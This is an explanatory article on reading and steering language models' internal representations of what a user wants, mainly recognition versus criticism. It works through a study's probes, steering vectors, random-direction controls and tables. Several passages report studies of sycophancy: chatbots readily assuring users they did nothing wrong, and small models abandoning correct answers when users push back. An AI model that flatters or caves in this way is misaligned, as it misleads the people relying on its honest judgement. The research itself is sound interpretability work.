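# Steering language models through their internal representations of communicative intent

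## Communicative intent and how it can appear inside a language model

Communicative intent is what someone is trying to accomplish by saying something, as distinct from the literal meaning of the words. A language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, can respond well to the words but miss the intent. Suppose a person who seldom shows anyone their work tells the model that they have finished a birdhouse, that it works now, and that they are proud of it. The model answers with a list of improvements, but the person wanted somebody to notice what they had made. The list may be sensible, and it would have been the right reply if the person had begun by asking for blunt criticism.

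Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used this message to test whether fairly small open models (models whose internals anyone can inspect) represent the difference internally even when their replies don't reflect it, and whether an experimenter can make the replies reflect it. To change the replies, he used activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes while it writes. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kwon knew of no earlier work that treated the goal of the person writing as something to read and steer in this way. Most knowledge about steering therefore comes from work on other properties of text, and applying it to intent requires a further inference.

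### Saying and meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of the distinction between what a speaker says and what they mean. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other person replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but may have meant that he is the sort of person who yields to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice called this implied meaning an implicature. A hearer can work it out because people in conversation normally expect one another to cooperate by making contributions that suit the purpose of the exchange and are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. It is strange to mention unprompted that a bank employee hasn't been to prison, so the hearer looks for an interpretation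 that explains why the speaker said it.

Grice held that what a speaker means on a particular occasion depends entirely on what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that intention, and to treat it as part of his reason for believing her. She uses no words. Intent in this sense is a state of the person, and a message is only evidence about it.

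The theory of speech acts adds a classification of what people do with utterances. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, sorted them mainly by their point:

- An assertive, which Searle called a representative, commits the speaker to something's being true: "It is raining."
- A directive tries to get the hearer to do something: "I order you to leave."
- A commissive commits the speaker to a future action: "I promise to pay you the money."
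- An expressive conveys the speaker's feeling about something already taken for granted: "I apologise for stepping on your toe."

Searle had a fifth class, declarations, for utterances such as "You're fired" that bring about the very thing they state. It matters little here.

Grammar is a poor guide to these classes. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question but usually works as a directive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a central tenet of the field is that the content of an utterance can stay fixed while its force varies. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) builds a benchmark on this principle by keeping a question's wording constant and changing the situation. Without context, "Have you done your homework?" is a plain inquiry. A stern father who asks it while his daughter is gaming is telling her to stop playing and get to work. A panicked student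 who asks it among her classmates is revealing that she has not finished her own.

The same is true of the birdhouse message. "It works now" is an assertive in form, but after a remark about pride it is closest to an expressive, and after a request for bluntness it becomes part of a directive to find faults. The fit is loose, because someone who shares a birdhouse with pride also wants the hearer's acknowledgement, which none of Searle's classes captures exactly. Kwon draws finer distinctions than Searle, separating recognition from criticism and a wish for support from a wish for help.

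### Whose intent

Work on language models applies the word "intent" to three different parties, and it is easy to slide between them.

One possible source of communicative intent in a language model's input is the person writing to the model. If someone writes about a birdhouse they made because they want recognition, getting recognition is the sender's intent. This intent is distinct from the sender's other attributes, such as age or expertise, and from the beliefs of a character in a story the model is reading.

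The model's own reply can also have a purpose, in the sense that a reader can describe it as an attempt to console, persuade or mislead. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful, the share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt supplied facts about the test questions. The experimenters used only the prompt to change the goal of the answerer the model was imitating, without directly editing the model's internal representations.

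The third party is the writer whose text the model continues. Models learn mostly from documents that people wrote for their own reasons. The writer of a half-finished product review, for example, means to praise the product or criticize it. In a chat, this writer is the user for one turn and the assistant for the next, so the three parties overlap. This creates a practical problem for steering. Suppose an experimenter collects conversations in which users ask for criticism and receive it, then extracts whatever the model's internal activations have in common. The result might encode that the user wants criticism, that the reply is critical, or a blend of the two. These occur together in the examples, but intervening on one may not have the same effect as intervening on the other.

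### Hidden states, probes and the steering equation

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass the tokens through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, the model computes a hidden state, also called an activation, for each token. This is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer takes the list from the layer before it, along with information from earlier tokens, and adds its own result to the list. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

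A list of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies, so that hidden states from messages seeking criticism might lie further along it than hidden states from messages seeking recognition. Researchers look for such an arrangement with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on labelled examples. A linear probe computes a score

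s = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A positive score might mean "criticism" and a negative one "recognition". If the probe classifies messages that it did not see in training, the intent is readable from the hidden states. Success alone leaves open what the probe has latched on to, which may be a telltale word.

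Steering intervenes on the same numbers. Its basic equation is

h' = h + αv.

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position, and v is the steering vector, which has the same number of entries as h and sets the direction of the change. The strength, or coefficient, is α, and h' is the altered hidden state that the later layers receive in place of h. For example, if h = (2, 1), v = (0, 1) and α = 3, then h' = (2, 4). A negative α moves h in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged. Experimenters usually repeat the addition at each token as the model generates text.

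Applying the probe to h' gives a new score of s + α(w · v). Adding any vector v that is not orthogonal to the probe's weights w therefore changes the score, and the experimenter can make the change as large as they like by scaling α. Whether the text also changes has to be tested, because it depends on what the later layers compute from the altered state.

### Why a text predictor might represent intent

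Andreas argued that a system which learns only to predict words might still contain something like an intent. He started from the belief-desire-intention model, a framework for describing agents that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this model, an agent has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D about how the world should be, and from these it forms intentions I. Some are communicative intentions, which concern what to convey to others so that they will act in ways that serve the speaker's desires. Acting on a communicative intention produces an utterance U.

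A collection of text then arises in three steps. A writer comes along with some beliefs and desires, with probability p(B, D). The writer forms an intention, with probability p(I | B, D), and puts it into words, with probability p(U | I). A model in training sees only the words. But by the ordinary rules of probability, the best prediction of the next token x from the text so far, t, is

p(x | t) = Σ p(x | I, t) p(I | t),

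where the sum runs over the intentions the writer might have. The last factor, p(I | t), is an estimate of what the writer is up to. Andreas's own illustration is a sentence that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else a person who believes this would believe.

The equation describes an ideal predictor, and real networks may approximate the same predictions without computing that factor in any form an experimenter could find. Andreas therefore made two empirical claims. The first is that models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, or of people mentioned in it, though he describes the resulting representations as approximate and partial. The second is that these representations then drive prediction, so they influence the generated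 text in the way a person's state of mind influences what the person writes.

Andreas illustrated both claims with a toy encyclopedia. Its articles consist of simple propositions and come from three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without author labels. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token of an article identified the author type with 98% accuracy on unseen articles. He then fixed the network's initial state to the average state from A-type articles, and the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Without this intervention, only 31% of its articles were consistent with an A-type author.

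The result is clean because the world is tiny. The authors differed in their beliefs and had no purpose in writing, so the experiment shows that prediction alone can produce a readable, controllable variable for the *kind of author*. A wish for recognition is much harder to identify. The intervention also differed from the steering equation, because Andreas replaced the starting state, whereas steering adds a vector to the existing state.

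In an older study of real text, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without star ratings, to predict one character-sized piece of text at a time. One of the units tracked sentiment. On film reviews from the site IMDB, a threshold on that unit separated positive from negative reviews with 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers held the unit at +1 throughout generation, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote unfavourable ones. Some of the "negative" samples still contained praise, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews more than five to one in the training data. Radford and colleagues printed random samples but gave no success rate.

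Andreas treats this unit as a representation of the reviewer's communicative intention, which is to express an attitude towards the product. It seems equally possible that the unit is only a running estimate of the text's local sentiment, which would pass the same tests without representing anybody's purpose. Sentiment and purpose nearly always coincide in product reviews, so these data cannot distinguish the two readings. Distinguishing them requires messages whose wording stays the same while the intent changes, which is how Kwon built the birdhouse messages.

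Both of these networks were recurrent, an older design. For transformers, Andreas cites a 2021 study in which Belinda Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a beaker to make the beaker empty. The model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out. This is evidence that editing a representation can control a fact in the world the text describes, but it doesn't show control over an intent. Andreas concluded that the experiments he surveyed reveal only narrow parts of beliefs, desires and intentions that are useful for specific tasks, not a general-purpose representation of them.

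### Three questions to keep apart

None of this requires a model to have intentions of its own. Andreas explicitly denied that the toy encyclopedia network has them. It cannot maintain a consistent set of beliefs across samples, so as a whole it is not an agent with something to communicate, though it encodes a good deal about agents. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) objects more broadly that Gricean theories rest on assumptions specific to humans and suit predictive systems badly. This objection has force when Gricean terms describe the model as a speaker, but much less when they describe the person who made the birdhouse, because that person certainly had an intent, whether or not the model's hidden states carry information about it.

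A probe tested on unseen messages can show whether a model represents an intent, provided the experimenter has ruled out that the probe relies on telltale words. The model's ordinary replies are enough to show whether it acts on the intent by default. The intent is steerable if changing its representation changes the output in the intended way. Testing this requires intervening on the representation and comparing the resulting replies with unsteered ones.

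Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. On 400 hard items from Arai and Ren's benchmark, the best of twelve models picked the intended meaning 67% of the time, against an average of 88% for people. The researchers selected those items partly because models and annotators had disagreed on them, so the gap on everyday questions is probably smaller, and stronger models have appeared since. The score also measures only answers. A model that chose wrongly may have contained no information about the speaker's intent, or it may have contained that information and failed to use it. Steering results can mislead too, because a vector that makes replies shorter and vaguer will remove unwanted criticism of a birdhouse even if it has nothing to do with what the sender wanted.

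## A worked case: people who share their work for recognition or for criticism

Kwon's study covers reading, default behaviour and steering, in that order. Most of the paper checks whether apparent successes have uninteresting explanations, and several of these checks went against the method. Anyone who wants to steer by a different intent would need to run much the same checks.

### Messages that end the same way

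Kwon built two-part messages about 60 objects, such as a birdhouse. The opening sets the intent. In eight phrasings the sender shares the object without asking for an evaluation, and in eight others asks for a critical assessment. The ending is neutral, as in "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." It has three versions, but the recognition and criticism messages for a given object always use the same one. Stimuli like these are surface-matched, meaning the wording where the experimenter takes the measurement stays fixed while the intent changes.

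The measurement was the hidden state at the last token. Both messages end with the same words, so any difference between the two hidden states must come from the openings. The model's layers carry information from the opening forward to the last token.

The layers could still be carrying forward only a trace of the word "blunt", which a probe could learn to associate with criticism. Kwon therefore tested the probe on held-out phrasings. He grouped the openings into eight pairs, each with one opening per intent, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth, then rotated until every pair had served as the test. Memorising words gives a probe little help when the test messages use different ones.

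To check that the phrasings were different enough, he put a bag-of-words classifier through the same procedure. This kind of classifier uses only which words a message contains and how often, not their order or meaning. It scored 0.48 on the messages used with his main model, where guessing would score 0.50. For contrast, he also ran a deliberately leaky version, with distinctive openings and no held-out phrasings. In that version, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer he examined, even an early one, as it would if it were only recognizing words.

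Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show how misleading a direction can be without this precaution. They looked for one that predicts whether a small model will abandon a correct trivia answer when the user pushes back. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, a difference of means seemed to find one, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The score fell to 0.53 when they tested it only on questions they hadn't used to build it. Each hidden state had about 30 times as many entries as there were conversations, and with that many dimensions the method can separate almost any labelling of its own examples. The same procedure scored 1.00 on a property certain to be there, whether the prompt contained any pushback, so it could find a real direction.

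To guard further against this kind of overfitting, Kwon compressed each hidden state to at most 40 numbers before training the probe. He also ran the whole procedure ten times with the intent labels shuffled. Shuffled labels carry no information about intent, so the accuracy in those runs is what the procedure reaches by chance.

### What the probe could read

The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about three billion parameters and 36 layers. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24. It also reached 1.00 on the five other models that Kwon later steered, which came from four families in all. The bag-of-words classifier stayed between 0.46 and 0.48.

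Perfect accuracy is not very impressive here, because the openings nearly state what the sender wants. Only the criticism messages contained a request, so the probe might also have been detecting requests in general. Kwon rewrote the recognition openings as requests too ("please just celebrate this with me"). On the four models he tested, the probe's best accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00. The bag-of-words score rose to 0.69, because people ask for celebration and for critique in different words. The rewritten messages therefore control for the presence of a request but not for vocabulary, which the original messages did control for. Because the probe succeeded on both sets, it is unlikely that either requests or vocabulary alone explain its accuracy.

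Kwon also used a harder test, closer to Grice's idea of meaning more than one says, with messages in which the context implies the intent and no phrase states it. He found that probes could decode this inferred intent too. On Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model that he probed but did not steer, accuracy was 0.93 for inferred intent and 0.99 for stated intent. People who share something for recognition tend to write more warmly, but he reports that the intent remains decodable after separating it from warmth.

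The probes also worked on base models, which are trained only to predict text, so the intent representation doesn't depend on training the model to be a considerate assistant. This agrees with Andreas's suggestion that learning to predict text can, on its own, lead a network to represent something about the writer.

### What the models wrote without steering

Kwon counted a reply to a message seeking recognition as honouring the intent if it acknowledged the object and offered no feedback, critique or help. Kwon used an automatic filter to remove replies that were too short or repetitive, then sorted the rest using a list of expressions that offer feedback. Qwen2.5-3B honoured the intent in 39 of 60 cases (65%).

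How bad that is depends on how one classifies a reply such as "That's fantastic! Here are a few tips." The word list counts it as a failure. As a cross-check, Kwon used a second classifier that compares a reply's overall meaning with sample acknowledgements and sample feedback. It tended to count warm replies with tips as acknowledgements. On unsteered replies, the two measures agreed only 57% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the honouring rate was 0.60 by the word list but 0.90 by the second measure, which would leave very little to repair.

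Kwon concludes that his word list does not inflate the effect, because the alternative misses unsolicited advice. That is right only if unsolicited advice in a warm reply is a failure, which is a judgement about what the sender would have liked. Kwon, who designed the experiment, and two volunteers labelled replies by hand to validate the measure, but none of the three was a sender sharing their own work.

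Kwon's figures suggest that the default failure is milder than the "discard" he describes, in which the model represents the sender's intent but does not use it in the reply. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B offered feedback on 77% and 80% of messages when the sender asked for criticism, but on no more than 40% when the sender wanted recognition. The sender's intent, or at least the wording that expressed it, already had a large effect on their replies.

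Even a complete failure would not prove that the model had dropped the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state contain Z exactly. The model gives the option "0" a score of 0 and the option "1" a score of Z − 2, then picks the higher. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers "0" and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the hidden state is always right. The output scores still contain Z, because the second score reveals it, but Z never changes which option scores higher.

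A wish for recognition could work the same way, making a plain "Congratulations" more likely, but not likely enough to become the reply. In that case, steering would strengthen an influence that already reaches the output. Kwon's word "discard" implies instead that the model had cut off the influence and steering restores it, but his data are not enough to tell which is right.

### Steering towards recognition

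Kwon had set a minimum requirement that steering towards criticism must produce more offers of feedback than steering towards recognition at the same strength. The obvious approach, steering at layer 24 with the difference of means, did not meet it. Layer 24 was where the probe first reached 1.00, and the difference of means is the average hidden state for recognition messages minus the average for criticism messages.

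What worked was a different vector at a later layer. Kwon used logistic probes, and the weights w of such a probe are themselves a direction. He fitted them afresh to the uncompressed hidden states at layer 30, scaled the result to length 1, and added it during generation at the position from which the model predicts its next token:

h' = h + c · m · u

Here u is the scaled direction, m is the average length of a hidden state at that layer, and c is the strength. The factor m makes strengths comparable between layers and models. It also shows how large the intervention is, since at c = 1.0 the experimenter adds a vector as long as a typical hidden state.

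With the steering strength c at 0, Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish for recognition in 65% of the 60 cases. This rose to 82% at 0.5 and 98% at 1.0. At 1.5 the text became incoherent, and Kwon excluded those results. The usable range therefore ends not far above 1.0, the strength that gave the best score.

Kwon concluded that the kind of direction matters, and that a vector which merely separates the two groups of hidden states does not recover the behaviour. The experiment cannot quite establish this, because the failed and successful attempts differed in both method and layer, and he did not try each method at each layer. One of his later results suggests that the layer may explain the difference. When he steered at a range of depths, layer 24 gave 0.67, practically the unsteered rate, and according to his description he was again using the logistic vector. So the logistic direction seems to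 fail at layer 24 as well. Whether a difference of means would succeed at layer 30 is unknown.

Of the six models, those with room to improve benefited. The table gives the share of recognition messages that each model honoured, with 95% intervals in brackets. Kwon obtained the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 60 items.

| Model | Steering layer | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30 of 36 | 0.65 (0.53–0.77) | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) |
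| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 28 | 0.60 (0.47–0.72) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 0.57 (0.45–0.68) | 0.85 (0.75–0.93) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 of 48 | 0.82 (0.72–0.92) | 0.90 (0.81–0.97) |
| Mistral-7B | 22 of 32 | 0.88 (0.80–0.95) | 0.92 (0.83–0.98) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 of 32 | 0.93 (0.87–0.98) | 0.96 (0.91–1.00) |

Model size does not explain the pattern. Phi-3.5-mini is among the smallest of the six and had the best unsteered score, while the much larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.78. Kwon also looked for a geometric explanation and set a criterion before running the test. He expected the intent direction to align more closely with the model's choice of opening words in the three models that already gave recognition when people wanted it. Two of them fit the prediction, but Phi-3.5-mini had the weakest alignment of all, and he reported the result as inconclusive.

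The figures in the steered column are probably a little too high, because when an experimenter tries many layers on a set of messages and reports the best, some of the gain is luck. To avoid this, Kwon repeated the experiment for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the layer and strength on one part of the messages and measuring on the rest. Honouring rose from 0.70 to 1.00 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.53 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B. For the other four models, he chose the layer on the same items he used for evaluation. Three of those had little room to improve, so Qwen2.5-7B's is the only substantial gain that wasn't checked on separate messages.

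### Reading early, steering late

Kwon then measured how well the probe could read the intent at each layer and how much steering there helped. On Qwen2.5-3B, high probe accuracy at a layer clearly did not mean that steering there would work. The probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering at that layer had no effect. Steering worked only between layers 28 and 33, with its best result of 1.00 at layer 28.

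The opening of the reply also takes shape at layer 28. Kwon used a logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer directly into word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. The probability of openings such as "Congratulations" stayed flat through the earlier layers, then jumped at layer 28.

The evidence for the same gap is weaker on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe reached 0.99 at layer 10, and Kwon places the first recovery at layer 14 because the interval at layer 10 still overlaps the unsteered one. But steering at layer 10 already raised honouring from 0.57 to 0.77. Overlapping intervals are weak grounds for concluding that steering there had no effect, especially when both figures come from the same 60 messages.

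Kwon cautions that the gap may be a general effect of depth. Probes often succeed at earlier layers than steering does, even for features that models act on, and he had no comparable layer-by-layer measurement for an intent the model already honoured. He also looked for a single component responsible for the failure by switching off, one at a time, late attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Switching off the late head with the largest effect changed one reply in sixteen, as did switching off an early head included as a control.

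### An instruction did nearly as well

A model can perhaps be told to honour recognition instead of being steered to. On Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction about what the sender wanted raised honouring from 0.65 to 0.93. Steering without an instruction raised it to 0.98, but the two intervals overlap, so Kwon claims no advantage for steering. Using both raised it to 1.00.

When Kwon gave the model a vaguer instruction, to "consider what this person is looking for", honouring fell to 0.45. He suggests that the model treats an instruction to be attentive as permission to help. The drop is 12 messages out of 60 and its interval slightly overlaps the unsteered one, so the true effect may be smaller, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. This is a curious result, given that a probe reads the model's representation of what the sender wants with perfect accuracy.

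### Would any push have done it?

Adding a vector as long as the hidden state is a large enough disturbance to change what a model writes, whatever the vector's direction. The standard control is to add random vectors of the same length, called norm-matched directions because a vector's norm is its length. Kwon used a score S to compare the vectors. He steered the model on 24 messages, first towards criticism and then towards recognition. S is the number of replies offering feedback in the first condition minus the number in the second. A vector that controls this intent should have a high positive S.

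On Qwen2.5-3B, steering along the learned direction produced 17 offers of feedback one way and 3 the other, so S was 14. On Qwen2.5-7B the counts were 19 and 3, so S was 16. None of 48 random directions had as large an effect on either model, which gives a p-value of 1/49, or about 0.02, the lowest possible with that many directions. The random scores centred near zero, as expected, but the largest in absolute size were 13 on the 3B model and 15 on the 7B model, each within one reply of the learned direction's score.

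Kwon also computed twelve directions from shuffled intent labels. This is a stricter test because these directions come from the same hidden states by the same method and differ only in their labels. Their highest scores were 10 and 9, though in an earlier run one of them had tied with the true direction on Qwen2.5-7B. He reports that tie and therefore gives this control less weight.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned direction did no better than the most extreme random one in Kwon's test, which used replies of 45 tokens, a couple of sentences at most. In a separate exploratory experiment on the same model, a random direction raised honouring from 0.56 to 0.69, while the direction under test raised it to 1.00. A good part of a steering effect can evidently come from the push itself, regardless of its direction. If a study reports only the rise from unsteered to steered, readers can't tell how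 much.

Kwon also tested whether late-layer steering only makes the model begin with "Congratulations", with the rest of the reply following from that opening and the represented intent playing no part. He used replies of 100 tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, he deleted the first sentence of every reply and scored the rest. S was 14 with or without the first sentence, so the steering had changed the body of the reply. He also steered directly along the direction that favours congratulatory openings. This left only 2 of 24 replies coherent on Qwen2.5-7B and had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

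The steering effect faded in longer replies from the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, which is a serious weakness. S fell from 14 at 45 tokens to 4 at 100 tokens, well below the random maximum of 12. When steered towards recognition, the model still began by acknowledging the object but then drifted back into advice, and the number of replies offering feedback rose from 3 to 17 out of 24. With the first sentence removed, S was slightly negative. On Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the learned direction's S of 7 was now clearly above the random maximum of 3. The evidence that the learned direction does more than a random one therefore depends on the length of the reply, and in opposite ways on the two models. For someone who wants to use the method, the fading is the greater worry, because 100 tokens is still a short answer for a chatbot.

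### Criticism that the sender asked for

A vector meant to represent what the sender wants might only turn feedback on or off. Kwon applied the same recognition vector to messages whose senders had asked for criticism. On the two Qwen models, the share of replies that offered criticism fell from 0.77 to 0.07 and from 0.80 to 0.12, and people who had asked for bluntness got congratulations instead. The share fell less on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.68 to 0.42.

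Kwon interprets this as the steered intent overriding the request. His argument that the intent direction is not just a switch for feedback is geometric. He fitted a second direction to the replies alone, separating those that gave feedback from those that only acknowledged, and calculated the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was between 0.09 and 0.13 on the three models, while random directions gave 0.01 to 0.09. The intent direction is therefore nearly perpendicular to this particular feedback direction.

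This evidence is weaker than it sounds, as Kwon partly concedes. He estimated the feedback direction from the unsteered replies the models happened to give, and a noisy estimate in a space of thousands of dimensions will be nearly perpendicular to almost everything, including the true feedback direction if there is one. He claims only that the two are separable. The steering results can't settle the matter either, because the vector would remove requested criticism whether it rewrites the sender's intent as "wants recognition" or just switches feedback off. Telling these apart would require testing a behaviour that a wish for recognition should change but a feedback switch should not.

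The distinction hardly matters in practice. Applying this vector to every message would spare the shy birdhouse builder unwanted criticism, but it would also withhold criticism from nearly everyone who wanted an honest opinion. A system would have to check the intent first and steer only when a probe detects a wish for recognition. Kwon warns against using the vector as a general way to suppress feedback.

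### Two other intents

Kwon tried the procedure on two further contrasts, with opposite results. In the first, the sender wants either to vent about a problem or to solve it. Probes distinguished these intents almost perfectly on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering raised the share of people who wanted to vent and were not offered solutions from 70% to 98% on Qwen2.5-3B, while Llama-3.1-8B started at 88% and had little room to improve. But much of this contrast can be detected from vocabulary alone. The bag-of-words classifier reached 0.79, and Kwon doubts that one can write a message asking to vent without venting words, so some intents may not allow surface-matched stimuli.

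The second contrast avoids that problem. The sender describes a difficulty, and only the surrounding context suggests whether they want support or practical help. The bag-of-words classifier scored 0.57 on all six models, while probes scored between 0.71 and 0.86, so the probes could detect the intent even though nobody had stated it. The unsteered models acted on it only slightly. Mistral-7B, which showed the largest difference, offered solutions to 47% of those who wanted practical help and 22% of those who wanted support.

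Steering towards support raised the share of suitable replies, but random directions of the same length moved the replies just as far. The learned direction had an S of 6 on Qwen2.5-3B and 11 on Phi-3.5-mini, against maximums of 19 and 16 for random directions, and Kwon recorded the steering as a failure. Of the three contrasts, only this one has an intent that is entirely implied and concerns something other than feedback, so it is the closest to what a chatbot would face when a user hints at what they want. The clean steering result came from the contrast in which senders nearly state their intent.

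### Evidence from outside the study

Nearly all of these messages came from templates that Kwon wrote. He also wrote 23 messages without a template, such as one from somebody who had just run a first five kilometres. The probe classified all 23 correctly, and steering raised honouring from 0.62 to 1.00. He calls this a smoke test, meaning a quick check that nothing is obviously broken, and it deserves no more weight than that because he wrote both sets. All the steered models have at most 14 billion parameters and belong to generations released in 2023 and 2024. There appears to be no independent replication as of October 2026.

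The closest study to this case started from a different question. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) investigated why chatbots so readily assure people that they did nothing wrong. They asked language models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the writer of a message was seeking validation, emotional support, information and so on. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the hidden states of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and steered the models along the probes' directions.

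Strengthening the model's assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support generally made replies more validating, and strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical assistance made them less so. General reply quality, as scored by another model, fell by about 10% at most within the range of strengths used. Steering along directions trained on sycophantic replies themselves reduced quality by more than half in the worst case. This gives some support to Kwon's idea that what the model thinks the sender wants is a different and better target than the behaviour. However, steering towards "the user wants objectivity" had the wrong effect, making replies more evasive.

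But these probes are less well controlled than Kwon's as evidence about intent. Cheng and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole message, including the telltale words, and took their labels from models' guesses about the sender, whereas Kwon fixed the intent when he wrote the messages. They acknowledge that their directions may capture linguistic features that merely correlate with the assumption. The study makes it more plausible that models of 70 billion parameters can be steered by something like the sender's intent, but it doesn't show that the intent, rather than a correlated feature, produces the effect.

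It also raises a doubt about what honouring an intent should mean. The researchers showed people 48 messages that implicitly sought reassurance. When participants judged what the writer wanted from another person, 94% of their answers were reassurance or emotional support. When they imagined sending the same message to an AI system, the figure was 58%. The addressee was not the only difference, because the first question asked what somebody else was seeking and the second asked what the participants themselves would expect. A second task with more similar wording also found a shift towards information and practical help. Some people who tell a chatbot about a birdhouse may therefore welcome the list of improvements that they would resent from a friend. Kwon allows for this when he says that his measure shows whether an intent can be made to govern the reply, and that a warm reader may rightly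 offer a gentle note.

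## Building a steering direction from examples of an intent

Most steering vectors come from comparing two sets of examples. To build one for an intent, an experimenter writes messages that express it and messages that express a contrasting one, runs both sets through the model and records the hidden states. A formula turns the two sets of hidden states into a direction, which the experimenter scales to a standard length and tests on messages not used to build it. Writing the examples is harder than computing the direction, because the direction captures whatever separates the two sets, and only careful writing can ensure that the intent is what separates them.

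### Writing the examples

Ideally, the two messages in a pair differ only in intent. Kwon's birdhouse messages come close, but their openings have to differ to convey the intent, and any difference between them besides intent can also affect the direction.

Differences in wording are the easiest to deal with. If the experimenter writes eight phrasings of each intent, a word that occurs in only one of them contributes about an eighth as much to the direction as it would if it occurred in all eight. Length needs more care, because if the messages that ask for criticism are always longer, their last tokens come later in the text, and the direction may partly encode position or length.

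Tone is harder to separate from intent because the two often occur together. Someone who wants recognition tends to write warmly, so a vector built from natural examples may only make replies warmer. A warmer reply can easily be mistaken for one that gives the sender the recognition they want.

One remedy is to vary tone and intent independently. Kwon did this for messages that only imply what the sender wants. A birthday present for the sender's mother suggests a wish for recognition, and a piece for a portfolio suggests a wish for criticism, but the first situation is also warmer. He therefore wrote warm and neutral versions of both intents, trained a probe to tell the intents apart in the warm messages, and tested it on the neutral ones. It scored 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would score 0.50. Much of what separates the intents in warm messages therefore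 doesn't carry over to neutral ones on the Llama model. With all four combinations of tone and intent, an experimenter can subtract the average activation for criticism from that for recognition within each tone, then average the two differences, which largely cancels the warmth.

It takes less work to put an instruction in front of half the prompts. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Truth is objective". Half of the prompts began with a prefix, for example one telling the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. This works for almost anything that fits in a sentence, but the two halves also differ in length and in whether they contain an instruction. The prefix also tells the model how to behave,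 so the direction concerns the model's reply. To capture the writer's intent, both halves would need a prefix of the same form, saying in one half that the writer wants recognition and in the other that the writer wants criticism. Even then, the direction might not cover intents that people only hint at.

The experimenter should set aside test examples before computing anything. As in Kwon's study, some phrasings and objects should never appear in the examples used to build the direction, and a third set should be used to choose the layer and the strength.

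### Difference of means, worked by hand

The simplest method records the hidden state at the same layer and token position for every message, then averages within each intent. If μ_R is the average for recognition and μ_C the average for criticism, the direction is

d = μ_R − μ_C, and its normalised form is u = d / ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The standard version for language models, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages the differences over matched pairs, which gives the same vector.

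Suppose a model had hidden states with only two entries, and that the first tracked what the sender wants and the second how warmly they write. (In a real model, nobody would know this in advance.) Three invented pairs might look like this:

| Pair | Wants recognition | Wants criticism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 5) | (1, 3) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (6, 7) | (3, 1) | (3, 6) |
| 3 | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) |

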